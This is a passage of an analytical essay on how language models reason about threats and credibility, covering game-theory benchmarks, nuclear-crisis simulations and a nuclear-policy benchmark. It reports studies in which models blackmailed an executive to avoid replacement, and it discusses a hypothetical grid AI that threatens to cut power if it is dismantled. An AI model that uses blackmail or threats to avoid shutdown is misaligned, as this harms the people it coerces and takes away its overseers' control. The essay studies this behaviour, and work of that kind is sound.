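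The researchers could compute exact equilibria for 27 of the games. Against an opponent that played the equilibrium strategy, the five leading models broke even, which is the best possible average result. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made an optimal decision 99.1% of the time.

The models also differed most in how well they looked ahead. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips per game in games where the best action depended least on later play, and 5 chips where it depended most. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 exactly how a programmed opponent would play, it found almost the best possible reply. Without this information, it achieved about 81% of what was possible.

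A model with these abilities should easily see that 0 is better than −5, and that the humans can see this too. But the betting games are zero-sum, so they contain no incredible threats, and no player has to choose between a demand and a disaster. The games test whether a model can find its best action, but not whether it would back down after announcing that it wouldn't.

Some other tests are less reliable than their scores suggest. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports errors in the first release of its own benchmark. The software had recorded default values as if models had chosen them, and had compared some answers with the wrong equilibrium. One apparent finding, that performance collapsed when the wording changed, came entirely from a zero that the analysis had inserted. Models that reason at length before answering are especially exposed to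 such errors, according to the audit, because they may run out of space before giving an answer.

### When models make threats

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether language models would blackmail people. In their best-known fictional scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with the company's. Some did so even when the replacement would have had the same goals.

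The paper's explanation is that training teaches models to comply to manage a threat, and that they switch to control when compliance can no longer remove it. This is speculative. A model might instead favour its own survival, or continue the story in the direction the scenario suggests.

If the executive refuses, exposing the affair will not save the model. But the model is about to be replaced anyway, so it may have nothing to lose by exposing him. E and B would then be roughly equal, as they were for a grid AI with generators that fully protected it, and the executive couldn't tell from the payoffs whether the model would carry out its threat.

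The blackmail result concerns making threats, but there is also some evidence about carrying them out. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which Claude accepted a loss to punish other players in repeated games and GPT-4o did not. Both models are now old, and punishment in a repeated game may bring later gains that make up for the loss. The study is still a reason not to assume that all models treat such losses the same way.

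How models respond to threats in experiments can also depend heavily on their instructions. In their surrogate-goal experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues told models to ignore threats that weren't credible, so the results don't show whether a model would have ignored them without that instruction.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne's study is the most detailed record of models threatening each other. He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play a game between the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

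On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. With a small probability, the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

Payne searched the models' written reasoning for ideas from Schelling.

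| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with explicit reasoning about commitment | 85% | 62% | 71% |
| References to credibility per game | 9.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Turns in which it treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |

These figures show that the models can use the concepts, but not that they would do so unprompted. The procedure required the models to assess each other's credibility every turn, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable.

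The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time overall. Claude and GPT-5.2 were above that average, while Gemini was at only 50%. A mismatch can also mean that a model went further than it had announced. At low levels of violence, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At middle levels, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, in 70% of cases it went further than it had announced, and in only 3% it held back. An opponent who treated Claude's announcements as exaggerated threats would have badly underestimated its actions.

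GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It won 75% of them, whereas in games without one it was restrained and lost every time to the other models. In one game with a deadline, it announced a serious escalation on turn 18 but did much less. Gemini noted this record of not following through and predicted a conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced and ordered a nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war.

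One possible explanation is that the deadline changed B. Earlier in the game, backing down left GPT-5.2 with time to recover, but on the last turns it meant certain defeat. A threat that was incredible on turn 5 can therefore be credible on turn 19, and a player's earlier retreats are weak evidence of what it will do when backing down has become much worse. Humans who had seen the grid AI retreat ten times would be unwise to expect an eleventh retreat if they were about to dismantle it. Payne's evidence for the effect of deadlines is limited, though, because the games with deadlines also had different stories.

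Threats rarely worked. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, from signals and alerts to actual strikes, where he could observe the opponent's response. The opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time once nuclear weapons were in use. Most successes went to models that had already shown they would follow through. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

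Accidents affected 86% of the games, so even a limited step was a probabilistic threat. GPT-5.2 ended up in an all-out nuclear war twice, both times after choosing a less extreme action, which in one case was a final nuclear warning. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and did so once.

The simulation doesn't show that language models never give in. The scenarios included warnings to the leaders, such as that an opportunity might not come again, and the games had winners and losers. A model that ordered a nuclear strike lost nothing outside the story. The simulation is valuable because it shows how these models reason about threats when asked to play a leader, but it can't show what a model would do if carrying out a threat would shut down its own computers.

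The design also leaves out the decision that defines an incredible threat. Both sides moved simultaneously, because Payne thought that taking turns would reduce a crisis to a simple backward-induction problem, so no model ever had to decide, after seeing a refusal, whether to carry out a threat that could no longer achieve anything. All three models are also out of date. Shadarevian and colleagues have already tested newer models from the same companies: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

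### The same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. The models had to advise a real country by choosing one of a few fixed options, such as making no threat, threatening conventional force or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked each model every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

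In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of their answers, depending on the model. They recommended nuclear use in less than 2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. These results don't show that the threats were bluffs, because the benchmark had no questions about what the country should do if its opponent ignored the threat.

The recommendations also depended on which country the models were advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and about 10% of the time for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies, since models often cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points.

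The models often answered the same question differently, which is a bigger problem for anyone trying to predict them. A model gave the same answer to a crisis question in all five runs only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Newer models may be more consistent, and the benchmark's developers stress that their results apply only to the versions they tested.

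The humans would therefore learn very little about the grid AI from a single simulated refusal. Suppose it would cut the power in one refusal out of five, just enough to make conceding worthwhile. If they ran five independent tests, it would still back down in all of them about a third of the time. They would need to run 14 tests to bring the chance of it backing down every time below 5%. They should also vary the story, the deadline and what happens to the AI if it backs down, because a model that is harmless in one version may not be in another.
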